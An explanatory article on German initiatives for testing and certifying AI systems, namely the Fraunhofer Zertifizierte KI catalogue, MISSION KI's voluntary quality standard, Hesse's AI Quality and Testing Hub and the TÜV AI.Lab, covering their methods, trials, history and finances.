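# Zertifizierte KI and Germany's other AI testing initiatives

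## Zertifizierte KI and its catalogue for testing AI systems

Zertifizierte KI ("certified AI") is a German research project that develops criteria, methods and software for testing AI systems. The Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (Fraunhofer IAIS), near Bonn, leads the project, and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds it. Its central document is a test catalogue of more than 160 pages, which describes what an assessor should check before calling an AI application trustworthy and what evidence should support that judgment.

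Four other German initiatives work on the same problem. MISSION KI has written a voluntary quality standard for AI systems that reuses parts of the Fraunhofer catalogue. The AI Quality and Testing Hub in the state of Hesse and the TÜV AI.Lab, part of the TÜV group of technical inspection companies, both offer testing as a service. KI-Absicherung, a car industry project that shared staff with Zertifizierte KI, worked on a safety argument for one function, pedestrian detection. A safety argument is a structured chain of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use.

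### Testing, standards and certificates

People often say "certification" when they mean a related activity, such as testing or writing standards. A laboratory tests a bicycle helmet, for example, by dropping it onto a steel block and measuring the shock inside. A parent cannot decide whether to buy the helmet from that measurement alone. Committees of manufacturers, laboratories and safety experts therefore write a standard that specifies how far the helmet should fall and how much shock is too much. Certification follows when an independent body confirms in writing that the model meets that standard.

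Conformity assessment is the wider legal term for the procedure that shows whether a product meets stated requirements. Depending on the product, the manufacturer may carry it out alone or must bring in an outside body. This affects how much others can rely on the result, since a manufacturer that assesses its own product has all the evidence and also the most to gain from a pass.

The European Union's AI Act, a law in force since August 2024, brings this machinery to AI. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025), in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, divide the systems it covers into five groups:

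- prohibited systems, such as those that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping;
- high-risk AI, which carries detailed duties on data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security;
- general-purpose AI, with lighter duties;
- systems that must tell people they are dealing with AI or with AI-made content;
- limited-risk systems, for which there are only voluntary codes of conduct.

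A system can count as high-risk because it is part of a product that already needs outside inspection under EU law, or because its use appears on a list that includes employment, education, law enforcement and emotion recognition. The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting it on the market. Some providers may do this themselves, while others need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments.

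A provider that follows an official European standard for the AI Act can presume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, but the standards committees missed their 2025 target for finishing these standards. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, January 2026) reported that the set was still incomplete. The Fraunhofer researchers had pointed out the lack of standards in 2021, when the Act was still a draft, and wrote their catalogue partly to fill that gap.

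### How the project came about

In May 2019, before the draft law, Fraunhofer IAIS and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, announced at an IT security congress in Bonn that they would develop a test catalogue for AI. They did so under KI.NRW, a platform that North Rhine-Westphalia had set up in late 2018 to promote AI in the state and whose office Fraunhofer IAIS runs. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Kompetenzplattform KI.NRW entwickelt mit Beteiligung des BSI einen Prüfkatalog* (2019), technical inspection organisations would later use the catalogue to judge AI applications. The group developing the catalogue included the legal scholar Frauke Rostalski from Cologne and the philosopher Markus Gabriel from Bonn. It published a white paper that year on the areas a test should cover and expected to finish the catalogue in early 2020, but did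 not finish it until July 2021.

The BSI and Fraunhofer IAIS formalised their cooperation on 24 November 2020, when their heads signed an agreement to develop test procedures that could serve as a basis for technical standards. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Künstliche Intelligenz sicher und vertrauenswürdig gestalten* (2020) names Zertifizierte KI as the first large project under the agreement. Companies would specify the tests they needed, help set the criteria and run pilot tests. The BSI brought long experience of setting and recognising test standards for IT security, and the catalogue's method draws a good deal on that field.

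The state's economics ministry funds the project, which began in March 2021. *Certified AI*, the project entry of the German standards institute DIN, lists the universities of Bonn and Cologne, RWTH Aachen and DIN as partners. The BSI and about 25 organisations from fields such as telecommunications, finance, chemicals and trade are associated partners. DIN runs "user circles", in which a wider group discusses results and checks them against real uses. It also brings suitable results into European and international standards work.

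The original end date was February 2026. DIN records an extension to December 2026, without a reason, and its entry names no follow-on project.

### How the test catalogue works

Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues published the catalogue in July 2021 as *Leitfaden zur Gestaltung vertrauenswürdiger Künstlicher Intelligenz* and its English translation in 2023 as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The catalogue is for developers, who can use it while building a system, and for outside assessors. It covers applications that rely on machine learning, in which a model learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

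An assessor starts with a short profile of what the application does, where people will use it, how it is built and which components it includes. Deciding which components to include takes some care, because the catalogue applies to the whole application in its setting, including the ordinary software around the model. For a self-driving car's pedestrian detector, the application under test includes a module that checks the model's output for consistency, but not the route planner.

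The assessor then works through six dimensions of trustworthiness, which divide into 19 risk areas.

| Dimension | Main question | Risk areas |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does the application put people at an unjustified disadvantage? | Unfair behaviour learned in development; control of dynamics |
| Autonomy and control | Is the split of tasks between person and machine appropriate? | Task distribution; information and empowerment of users |
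| Transparency | Can users and experts follow and reproduce the results? | Users and affected people; experts; auditability; control of dynamics |
| Reliability | Is the output correct, even when the input is slightly disturbed? | Standard cases; robustness; intercepting errors; uncertainty estimates; control of dynamics |
| Safety and security | Could a failure or an attack cause damage? | Functional safety; integrity and availability; control of dynamics |
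| Data protection | Are personal data and trade secrets safe? | Personal data; business information; control of dynamics |

"Control of dynamics" appears in five of the six because an AI application can pass a test and then get worse. Its environment may change so that new inputs no longer resemble the training data, or the model may keep learning in use and become different from the version that passed.

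Few applications need all of this. For each dimension, the assessor first carries out a protection needs analysis, rating the harm that a failure could do as low, medium or high. Poretschkin and colleagues took the idea from the BSI's *IT-Grundschutz*, a method for basic IT security. The assessor can skip any dimension rated low. This may be the case for fairness, for instance, when testing a factory machine that handles no personal data and whose results hardly affect anyone. Reliability can never rate low. Poretschkin and colleagues argue that if it made no difference whether the output was right, a random generator could replace the application, and testing it would have little point.

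For every remaining dimension, the assessor goes through the risk areas, works out which risks matter in this use, and writes down objectives that describe how much risk may remain. A program that suggests how to complete a handwritten word can be allowed more mistakes than one that verifies signatures on contracts. The objectives then need criteria, with numbers where possible. Poretschkin and colleagues give an example from machine translation, where the BLEU score measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. A proposal in Germany's roadmap for AI standards sets the minimum score at 35 for social media posts and 45 for doctors' letters.

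The catalogue sets no minimum values that apply to all applications. It lists accepted metrics, and whoever uses it must choose among them, set a target range and justify both. This is hard to avoid in a document supposed to fit every use of machine learning, since a threshold that suits one use would be too lax or too strict for another. But it is in tension with the project's aim of making evaluations comparable, because two competent assessors could set different target ranges for the same product and both follow the catalogue correctly.

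Once the criteria stand, the work runs in the opposite direction, from evidence up to a verdict. Developers can reduce a risk at four points: in the data, in the AI component, in the software around it, and in day-to-day operation. Each measure calls for one or more of three types of evidence:

- Documentation has to let a knowledgeable outsider see why the measure works.
- A test report has to describe the test data and the procedure as well as the result.
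- A process description has to spell out the steps that staff will follow in operation.

Before launch, an assessor checks only whether the planned processes would be good enough, so an application can pass before anyone uses it. An assessor may rely on the developer's own test results or run new tests. Poretschkin and colleagues say independent tests give a higher level of assurance.

An application that misses a criterion does not automatically fail. The assessor records the shortfall and later weighs it against the protection needs of the whole dimension. The assessor considers conflicts between dimensions last. Publishing more about a model makes it more transparent but can also help attackers target it. A deep neural network may recognise objects more accurately than a simpler model but be harder to understand. In such cases it may be impossible to reduce every risk to an acceptable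 level at once, so the assessor has to weigh the remaining gaps against each other and justify an overall judgement. The finished file is a safety argument in a broad sense, since it covers fairness and data protection as well as safety.

### A trial on an art installation

The most detailed public account of the catalogue in use comes from three researchers outside the project, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, of the technical university and the Know Center, a research company, in Graz, Austria. For their 2025 trial certification, they applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to RIOT, an interactive film by the artist Karen Palmer. A webcam records the viewer's face as they stand in front of a screen. Software called EmoPy classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, which determines how the film continues.

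In the protection needs analysis, Autischer and colleagues rated fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, and data protection as medium, and transparency and safety as low. To keep the work manageable, they examined only reliability and fairness in detail. RIOT failed the assessment. On reliability, they judged that it performed well enough for its purpose, but they found incomplete documentation and no proper robustness tests. They thought it could be certified for reliability if someone supplied the missing documentation and tests. The fairness result was worse because nobody had defined which groups the software might treat badly or how to measure this, and they saw no way to certify its fairness without major changes.

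Some of these problems were due more to RIOT than to the catalogue. Its developers had stopped working on it years before, so nobody could fill gaps or fix faults. The assessors had to assume that the installation used EmoPy's standard model unaltered, and they treated articles, videos and a TED talk as technical documentation. A company seeking a certificate would start from a better position.

Their other complaints would apply to any user. The questions deal with documents and never directly with code, which makes the catalogue nearly useless for a project that consists only of code. Some questions almost repeat each other. Those about data are scattered across many subsections, whereas a rival catalogue by five European audit institutions groups them together. There is little guidance on how to answer, and the process takes a lot of time. They did praise the overview of the application's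 life cycle and the clear distinction between the model and the software around it. *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* (2026), which builds the catalogue into a framework for job-matching software, also describes the process as documentation-heavy, but bases this on earlier use rather than a new trial.

The Graz group rebuilt the emotion recogniser for their 2026 follow-up so that they could repair it. This makes it possible to trace one requirement in full.

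1. The dimension is reliability, with medium protection needs, because a wrong guess spoils the experience but does no serious harm.
2. The relevant risk area is "standard cases", meaning wrong output on ordinary input. In the catalogue's numbering its first criterion has the code RE-R-SC-CR-01.
3. The criterion is a test accuracy of at least 60%. Since the catalogue prescribes no thresholds, this figure had to come from the assessors.
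4. The measures concern the data and the AI component: a third set of face images and a larger neural network.
5. The evidence is a test result of 68.19%, up from 53.88% on validation data for the rebuilt original. The criterion is met.

Rebuilding the system also revealed a fault that was not apparent from the documents. The rebuilt original had an average confidence of only about 27% in its answers, when guessing among four emotions would give 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability across the options, was 1.38. The maximum for four options is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the model was close to undecided on nearly every face. The improved version reached 78.7% confidence and an entropy of 0.53. In 2025, the same researchers had assessed the system from documents alone and found that it performed well enough. The rebuilt model may differ from the original in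 details, but the result is still a good argument against assessing AI this way.

The exercise also shows how much freedom the catalogue leaves assessors. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved system satisfied the fairness criteria, even though its accuracy for people aged 70 and over was 45.61%, well below the 60% they required overall. They could not find more training images of older faces, and argued that older people were not the main audience for the installation. They disclosed the gap and said that other uses would require a fix, which follows the catalogue's guidance on shortfalls. A stricter assessor could have used the same catalogue and failed the system. The group calls its exercise "self-certification", but it is not certification in the sense used here, because no independent body took part.

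### What the software tools add

Zertifizierte KI has also built tools for the kind of testing that the Graz group found revealing. *KI-Anwendungen systematisch prüfen und absichern*, a 2023 white paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, explains that ordinary software tests are not enough because testers can rarely check the parts of a trained model separately, as they usually can with a conventional program. The tools in the paper include AIBench for benchmarking, ScrutinAI for exploring a model's behaviour visually, a program for fuzzing, and methods for assessing uncertainty. A common software framework connects them, so that another tester can repeat a test and compare the results.

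An invented example from a car plant shows what a systematic search can add. Suppose a model checks camera images of car bodies for scratches. Its input space is the set of all images the camera could deliver, which is far too many to try. A normal test runs the model on a sample and reports average accuracy. A systematic search starts with the conditions that vary on the line, such as brightness, camera angle, paint colour and dust on the lens. With five settings for each, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 combinations, and software can run the model on images for every one. The model might miss every scratch on dark paint in dim light when the lens is dusty and the camera is at its lowest angle. If all combinations are equally common, failure in this one lowers average accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

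Fuzzing has the same goal but is less structured. It automatically alters inputs in large numbers and checks for failures. Both methods show the developer which images to collect next and give the assessor a test report to file under reliability. The search still depends on people choosing the right conditions to vary. If nobody thinks to include steam from the paint shop, for example, the grid will not reveal the problem.

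Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* presents the catalogue and the tools together to companies, for uses such as series production and quality control. The project has also had to address chatbots and image generators, which barely figured in 2021. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Studies and white papers* lists a later project paper that applies the catalogue's method to foundation models, the large general models on which developers now build many applications. Such a model can bring its own risks into an application that others build on it, and the assessor has to consider these too.

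### Has the project issued any certificates?

There is no sign that Zertifizierte KI has issued a certificate for an AI system. In his foreword to the catalogue, Andreas Pinkwart, then the state's economics minister, reported successful pilot tests with companies but described certificates from independent testing bodies as something for the future. The 2019 plan had already left the judging to technical inspection organisations, although KI.NRW's aims at the time included a quality seal for trustworthy AI. DIN describes the project's work as developing criteria, methods and tools and turning the results into commercial offers. Neither that description nor Fraunhofer IAIS's list of the project's publications mentions certificates. This absence is weaker evidence than a statement from the project would be, but a project with this name would be expected to announce its first certificate.

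The Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* lists a report, a quality seal and a certificate as possible results of testing an AI system. None of these, if based on the catalogue alone, would replace the conformity assessment that the AI Act requires for high-risk AI. Autischer and colleagues point out that the catalogue is not an official European standard. It can still supply much of the technical documentation for a conformity assessment. Poretschkin and colleagues designed it with this use in mind and matched it to several points of the documentation list in the 2021 draft of the Act.

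## MISSION KI's voluntary quality standard and what it took from Zertifizierte KI

MISSION KI, a federal programme to promote AI in Germany, produced a voluntary quality standard that draws on the Fraunhofer catalogue. The engineering academy acatech ran the programme from May 2023 to December 2025 with money from the federal digital ministry. The standard is for low-risk AI, MISSION KI's term for systems below the AI Act's high-risk threshold. The Act imposes little on these systems beyond some transparency duties, so their providers have no official procedure for showing that a product is good.

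### One strand of a larger programme

The project page, acatech's *MISSION KI*, gives a budget of €32.5 million, while the press release that announced the testing work, acatech's *MISSION KI* (2023), gives €32 million. The budget covered three strands, and acatech gives no separate figure for the quality standard. Besides the work on trustworthy AI, the programme built software for data spaces, which let companies and public bodies exchange data while keeping control of it. It also supported start-ups through a fellowship for founders and events that brought young AI companies together with established smaller firms.

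Besides the standard, the strand on trustworthy AI paid for two centres, in Berlin and Kaiserslautern, where small firms could get advice and the public could see AI exhibits. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) ran the one in Kaiserslautern. According to DFKI's *TrustifAI*, its researchers also developed test methods and tried them on five medical uses, from spotting skin cancer in images to forecasting demand for ambulances.

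In November 2023 acatech named six partners for the testing work: the AI Quality and Testing Hub, the TÜV AI.Lab, Fraunhofer IAIS, the consultancy PwC Germany, the electrical engineering association VDE, and the AI testing company CertifAI. When the partners presented the finished standard in Berlin two years later, VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) listed all of them except CertifAI, without explanation. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments* still includes CertifAI, so the omission alone does not show that the company left.

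### The links to Zertifizierte KI

When MISSION KI began, Maximilian Poretschkin, the first author of the Fraunhofer catalogue, said in Fraunhofer IAIS's press release *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) that the catalogue would be one basis for the institute's work on test procedures in the initiative. The press release also referred readers to the Zertifizierte KI website for more information.

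The finished standard bears this out. The OECD's *MISSION KI*, an entry in that organisation's online collection of tools for trustworthy AI, names three main sources for the assessment criteria:

- the Fraunhofer catalogue;
- VDE SPEC 90012, a VDE specification that uses the VCIO method (values, criteria, indicators, observables) to break an abstract value down into things an assessor can check;
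- AIC4, the BSI's set of criteria for AI cloud services.

The OECD does not trace individual criteria to their sources, so it is unclear exactly how much the standard took from Zertifizierte KI. Meyer-Vitali (2025), in *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung*, counted both Fraunhofer's catalogue and AIC4 among the important sources for anyone testing AI. A German project writing such a standard would therefore probably have used them even without Fraunhofer staff on the team.

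The two projects also came into contact through standards work. In September 2024 Philipp Heß of MISSION KI introduced a new working group on AI testing at the standards bodies DIN and DKE. Heß's *Vorstellung der Ad-Hoc-Gruppe KI-Prüfung* (2024) listed both MISSION KI's standard and Zertifizierte KI among the existing work that the group should connect. Two months later, three members of MISSION KI's staff spoke at the group's workshop in Berlin, as did Max Pintz of Fraunhofer IAIS, who spoke about platforms that automate AI tests. The workshop slides, DKE's *SMART Standards für skalierbare KI-Prüfung* (2024), do not name Zertifizierte KI, so they are evidence of contact with Fraunhofer IAIS more than with the project.

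The group wanted to publish a standard's requirements in a form that software can read. A testing platform could then measure a model and compare the result with the value the standard requires. The group planned to try this with MISSION KI's standard, on an AI system it had yet to choose. The method would work for only part of an assessment, since software cannot easily measure how a company organises its staff or collects its data.

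### How an assessment works

A company can carry out the whole assessment itself. It starts by describing the use case: the system's purpose, its components and interfaces, and where people will use it.

The company then carries out a protection needs analysis, as in the Fraunhofer catalogue, and usually rates the need as high, moderate or low. The OECD gives the example of software that distributes electricity. Non-discrimination matters little there because the decisions depend on technical values, but transparency matters a lot because operators and regulators must be able to find out why the software sent power where it did. If it meets conditions set out in the analysis, a company can drop all or part of any dimension except reliability.

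The company then examines the system in six dimensions, most of which have a close relative in the Fraunhofer catalogue.

| MISSION KI dimension | Topics | Closest match in the catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality, protection and governance | Quality and integrity; personal data; proprietary data; access | Data protection |
| Non-discrimination | Unjustified bias; accessibility; stakeholder participation | Fairness |
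| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability; external communication | Transparency |
| Human oversight and control | People's capacity to act; supervision | Autonomy and control |
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety | Reliability; part of safety and security |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to attacks on AI | Part of safety and security |

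The VCIO method divides each dimension into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables. The company grades every observable from A (strongest fulfilment) to D (the system does not meet the requirement). The grades depend on whether the company has met concrete expectations, such as carrying out a certain analysis, putting a measure in place or explicitly accepting a remaining risk. The company should back its grades with documents and technical tests.

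The company combines the grades into one rating per criterion and compares it with a minimum that depends on the protection need. A high need requires an A. The OECD states no minimum for moderate or low need, though the scale suggests that a lower grade is enough. The system passes if every criterion reaches its minimum.

The company records the result in a report, for which the standard includes a template. The result applies only to the version of the system that the company assessed. It lapses if the intended purpose changes, outside conditions change materially, or someone significantly modifies the system.

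### An invented example

In this invented example, a six-person firm sells an app that identifies wild mushrooms from a phone photo and tells the user whether they are edible. The app is neither on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses nor part of a product that needs outside inspection, so the firm can use the standard.

In the use case description, the firm writes that the app is for hobby foragers in Germany. It consists of an image model, a table of edible and poisonous species and a results screen. People use it in the woods, often in poor light.

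Although the app is legally classed as low-risk, the firm rates the protection need for reliability as high, because someone who trusts a wrong answer could die from eating a death cap. It rates the need for data protection as moderate, since photos can reveal where a user has been, and the need for cybersecurity as low. Non-discrimination mostly does not apply, but accessibility does, because a colour-blind user may not be able to tell a red warning from a green all-clear.

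The chain for reliability then looks like this:

- Value: reliability.
- Criterion: performance and robustness.
- Indicator: how often the app calls a poisonous mushroom edible.
- Observables: test results for each poisonous species, in good light and in bad, and what the firm has done about the errors it found.

The firm has tested every species carefully, but mostly on clear photos. Its ratings for this criterion combine to a B. Since high need requires an A, the app fails, however well it does on the other criteria.

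To fix this, the firm collects photos taken at dusk and retrains the model. It also makes the app refuse to answer when the model's confidence is low. VDE's *AI and Quality* (2026) describes this behaviour as part of robustness, meaning that a system should either handle unusual or disturbed input or stop in a controlled way and inform the user. In a new test, the app calls none of 300 death cap photos edible. The firm records the remaining risk and who accepted it, and the rating rises to an A. If the other criteria reach their minimums, the app passes.

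The pass would lapse if the firm replaced the image model with a very different one, or if it started selling the app to restaurants that buy from foragers, which would be a new purpose. The pass could also lapse without any decision by the firm, if new phone cameras processed colours so differently that users' photos no longer resembled the test photos.

### Where the standard departs from the catalogue

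The two documents are most visibly similar in their protection needs analysis. Both use three levels of need to decide how closely to examine each dimension, and both make reliability compulsory. The similar dimensions are weaker evidence of borrowing. The OECD traces the standard's dimensions to the ethics guidelines of an expert group set up by the European Commission, and anyone writing a German catalogue in these years could have taken them from there.

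MISSION KI scores all systems on one scale, and a system fails if any criterion falls below its minimum. This should make results easier to compare than under the Fraunhofer catalogue, which lets an assessor set the targets and still accept a shortfall. The Graz researchers, for example, accepted their emotion recogniser's poor accuracy for older people.

But it does not remove the assessor's discretion. Much of it moves to the protection needs analysis, because whoever rates the need also determines the grade required to pass. The mushroom firm could have argued that sensible people never rely on an app alone to decide whether to eat a mushroom, rated the need for reliability as moderate, and perhaps passed with its B.

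It is also somewhat unclear whether the bar applies to each criterion or to each dimension as a whole. In another passage of the OECD entry, which still uses the project's earlier term "minimum standard", the company compares an overall rating for each dimension with the protection need. Under that rule, a good fallback plan might make up for weak test results within the reliability dimension. Comparing each criterion separately, as described in the entry's summary of the November 2025 version, is stricter.

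MISSION KI also rearranged some of the catalogue's contents. The standard puts data quality and data protection in one dimension, which partly addresses the Graz group's complaint that the catalogue scatters its questions about data. The standard's listed topics do not include the catalogue's "control of dynamics", which covers changes after launch. Its rules on when a result lapses and its guidance on monitoring whether a result is still valid serve a similar purpose, and are in one place.

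### From a seal to a self-assessment

The partners originally promised a seal of approval, not just a procedure that companies could run themselves. VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) announced the seal, and acatech described a label that private and industrial users of AI could rely on. The plan was to write test standards, try them out and then base the seal on them.

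A year later, the slides from the Berlin workshop presented a voluntary "minimum standard" and did not mention a seal. At the launch in November 2025, VDE described a procedure that companies can carry out themselves and that ends in a test report. Outside validation had become optional. Fraunhofer IAIS still uses the heading "Voluntary AI quality label", but the text below it describes a minimum standard.

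The scope also seems to have narrowed. DFKI describes its quality criteria as particularly relevant to high-risk applications, and several of its medical trials concerned decisions about patients. The final standard covers only systems below the high-risk threshold. This limit seems reasonable, since providers of high-risk systems must follow the AI Act anyway and gain little from a second, voluntary set of requirements.

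The partners did not explain in their announcements why they dropped the seal. Money may have been one reason. A seal needs an organisation to award it, monitor the companies that hold it and withdraw it when a product changes, and MISSION KI ended about a month after presenting the standard. With a self-assessment, customers have to judge for themselves how honest and competent the provider was, instead of relying on someone else's check.

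### What a pass is worth

The OECD calls the outcome a "plausibility check". A pass means that the company's documented measures appear appropriate for the needs it has identified. The check does not quantify the remaining risk.

The mushroom app shows how large that risk can be. With no errors in 300 independent trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1% (roughly 3 divided by the number of trials), at the usual 95% confidence level. If users photographed 5,000 death caps in a season, a 1% error rate would mean about 50 dangerous answers. The firm could earn its A without knowing where between zero and about 50 the number would fall.

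The argument for the standard is that many of the firms it is meant for could not manage a more demanding method. Nora Dörr, who managed the project at VDE, points out that start-ups and small firms have limited staff and money for bringing AI systems to market, and says the standard helps them with both development and marketing. The law does not require them to have an outside assessment, so without the standard they would often have no structured assessment at all. In the example, the firm discovers that it never tested its app properly in bad light, which is useful to know even if no customer reads the report.

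The standard's value to buyers is less certain. VDE also recommends it for public procurement, where common criteria would let authorities compare products. But if companies set their own protection needs and award their own grades, a careless firm that rates its needs moderate may pass while a careful competitor that rates them high fails. Buyers would have to compare the protection needs and the evidence as well as the verdicts, or ask for outside validation, which would bring back some of the cost the standard was supposed to avoid.

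It is also unclear how cheap the method is. A firm that assesses itself pays no assessor, but its staff still have to run tests and write documents. Neither the OECD nor VDE estimates how long this takes.

### What remains after the project

The project left behind an open-source digital testing portal, available on GitHub. The portal guides a company through the assessment, stores the documentation and gives access to a collection of technical testing tools. Other organisations can keep using and adapting the software without MISSION KI. Someone will have to revise the criteria as technology and law change, but neither acatech's project page nor VDE's pages from 2026 name an organisation that has taken this on.

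VDE has offered consulting on the standard since February 2026. According to VDE's *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), the work begins with a workshop on the standard and the customer's use case. VDE and the customer then take turns working on the assessment and document the results together. The first 30-minute consultation is free, and VDE publishes no price for the rest. VDE knows the standard well, but the assessment is not an independent check because VDE helps produce it.

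There is little public evidence that the standard has been used. The OECD entry lists no use cases, although the list depends on user submissions. VDE's pages about its service name no customers. DFKI's medical trials tested methods that were still under development, so they do not count as uses of the final version.

Companies that want a mark to show their customers may turn to commercial providers instead. PresseBox published an announcement of a TÜV SÜD test mark for low-risk AI, and Tageblatt's *Soll Vertrauen stärken* (2026) reported in September that TÜV was planning an AI certificate.

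## Testing as a service at Hesse's AI Quality and Testing Hub and the TÜV AI.Lab

Zertifizierte KI and MISSION KI used public money to produce documents that anyone can read and use. A company that sells AI tests, or prepares others to sell them, needs customers. A customer wants a result for its own product by a certain date and usually decides who sees the result. Because the test methods are part of what the company sells, it has a reason to keep the details to itself. But it can keep its tests up to date for as long as customers pay, whereas a funded project ends when its grant runs out.

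The AI Quality and Testing Hub in Frankfurt sells its services to companies and public authorities. The TÜV AI.Lab develops criteria and test methods, and the TÜV companies that own it carry out the inspections.

### How the hub began

Hesse announced the hub in its spring 2022 AI strategy, the Hessische Staatskanzlei's *KI made in Hessen*. The hub was meant to combine research, standards work, test methods and regulatory sandboxes, protected settings where companies can try out AI applications under a regulator's supervision.

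The state of Hesse and the engineering association VDE founded the AI Quality and Testing Hub on 16 December 2022 and opened it two months later. Each put in €12,500 for half the shares. According to Land Hessen's *Unmittelbare Beteiligungen des Landes Hessen* (2026), the state still held its half on 1 September 2026.

In VDE's *New "AI Quality & Testing Hub" unveiled* (2023), the hub's first managing director, Michael Rammensee, said it would advise organisations and train their staff. The hub also planned to license quality-checked data sets for testing AI and to rent out simulation environments, for example for self-driving cars.

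The hub was entering a market with no recognised criteria for AI quality, no test tools and no standards to certify against, according to Sebastian Hallensleben, VDE's head of AI at the time. He gave VDE the example of a few small strips of tape on a stop sign, which can make an AI system read it as a 50 km/h sign.

### Courses, advice and technical work

The hub's best-documented work is a set of training courses. The AI Act requires organisations that use AI to make sure their staff know enough about it. In February 2025 the hub taught three courses on the basics, which were compulsory for all employees of Hesse's digital ministry and its State Chancellery, the office of the head of government. *KI in Hessen*, the state government's answer to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2025, describes the courses as a pilot and says the government was still working out what would follow.

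This sale is weak evidence of demand, since Hesse owns half of the hub. Kristina Sinemus, who runs the state's digital ministry (Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation), also sat on the hub's supervisory board. In August 2026 her ministry published a plan for AI in the state's own offices, *KI-Strategie für die hessische Landesverwaltung*. It provides for more training and for a catalogue of criteria to judge AI tools before staff can use them. The hub would be an obvious supplier of both, but the ministry does not mention it in the plan and gives two other organisations as examples of possible course providers.

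The *Beteiligungsbericht des Landes Hessen 2024* (2025), Hesse's annual report on the companies it part-owns, lists the hub's other core tasks as software, test methods, test criteria and advice. The intended customers are public authorities and industry, especially health, mobility and finance. When the report came out, the hub was concentrating on AI systems that must meet medical device rules. It was also writing software and test procedures for a consortium on trustworthy AI, evidently MISSION KI's.

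The state's list does not include audits. VDE says the hub helps customers find and fix problems before an auditor finds them. The hub therefore prepares customers for an audit, but someone else decides whether they pass.

### What the hub earns

The state's report also contains the hub's main financial figures. Those for 2024 are provisional.

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €36,000 | €131,000 |
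| Staff costs | €233,000 | €423,000 |
| Loss | €392,000 | €464,000 |
| Payments from Hesse, not counting fees for services | €388,000 | €100,000 |

Revenue more than tripled, but in 2024 it still covered less than a third of staff costs. There were six staff at the end of that year.

Land Hessen does not state how much VDE paid in, but the hub's accounts can be used to estimate it. In 2024 the hub lost €464,000, but its equity fell by only €263,000, from €405,000 to €142,000. Someone must therefore have added about €201,000, of which Hesse paid €100,000. The same calculation for 2023 gives about €774,000, of which Hesse paid €388,000. VDE therefore seems to have matched the state's payments almost exactly. Over the two years, the owners would have put in about €975,000, while the hub sold €167,000 worth of services.

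These losses show that in its first two years the hub depended on its owners about as much as a research project depends on its funder. Such losses are normal for a young company, and the law that was supposed to create its market had only just come into force.

Neither owner has published a customer list. Beate Mand, VDE's deputy chair and head of the hub's supervisory board, refers to projects with "various partners".

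### The AI Quality Testing Framework

Joachim Bürkle, who came from the IT subsidiary of the German railways, became the hub's managing director in July 2026. He is at least the third person in the post, after Rammensee and Cord Schlötelburg, who is moving to another job at VDE. VDE's *Joachim Bürkle Is the New Managing Director* (2026) also announced a product, the AI Quality Testing Framework. Mand said Bürkle's task was to establish it on the market.

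In a short public description, VDE says the framework can test "AI models of all kinds" for trustworthiness and security, in any industry and at every level of testing. VDE does not list the properties tested, the metrics or the pass marks, and does not name any standard or catalogue that the framework builds on. The hub had worked on MISSION KI's software and test procedures until shortly before, so it probably reused some of that work, but VDE does not confirm this.

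The claim to cover every kind of model deserves some caution. A framework this broad can leave the thresholds to its users, as the Fraunhofer catalogue does, or it can contain separate tests for each use, which would be a lot of work for a company of six. VDE also speaks of testing models, whereas the catalogue covers the whole application. Companies will have to ask the hub which approach they are buying.

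### The plans of 2022 and what came of them

By mid-2026 the hub had provided training and advice, contributed to MISSION KI's standard and delivered a test product. It had also held at least three international conferences on AI quality, the third during the federal government's digital summit in Frankfurt in 2024. The owners' later descriptions of its work don't include a regulatory sandbox, licensed data sets or simulation environments for rent. These were the more ambitious plans and probably the more expensive ones, since a simulator for self-driving cars alone is a large project.

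The hub also lost a partner. In 2022 the Hessische Staatskanzlei named the TÜV-Verband, the association of the TÜV companies, as a co-developer alongside the state and VDE, but the association did not become an owner. Ten months after the hub was founded, five TÜV companies set up their own lab.

### The TÜV AI.Lab and its owners

TÜV SÜD, TÜV Rheinland, TÜV Nord, TÜV Hessen and TÜV Thüringen founded the TÜV AI.Lab as a joint venture in October 2023. EUSAiR's *TÜV AI.Lab GmbH*, a partner profile from a European project on regulatory sandboxes, describes the lab's purpose as putting legal requirements for AI into practice. To do this, the lab develops measurable criteria and test methods and helps write standards. It also takes part in Safe AI Engineering, a research project on AI in cars.

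The AI Act requires, for example, that a high-risk system achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but an inspector cannot measure "appropriate". For a hypothetical system that looks for tumours in X-ray images, a measurable criterion might be that it finds at least 95% of tumours in a fixed set of images, and at least 93% when the tester adds a specified amount of noise. The test method would then have to specify how many images the tester needs, where they come from and how to add the noise. Inspectors in Munich and Hanover should then reach the same verdict on the same product.

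The lab's owners are in a different position from the hub's because they already have inspectors, customers and a name that people in Germany associate with safety. TÜV SÜD began in 1866 as an association for inspecting steam boilers and now employs about 30,000 people. The lab can be useful to its owners without selling inspections, because they can sell inspections themselves. The lab and TÜV SÜD also offer a free online tool, the AI Act Risk Navigator, that gives companies a first idea of which risk class their system belongs to.

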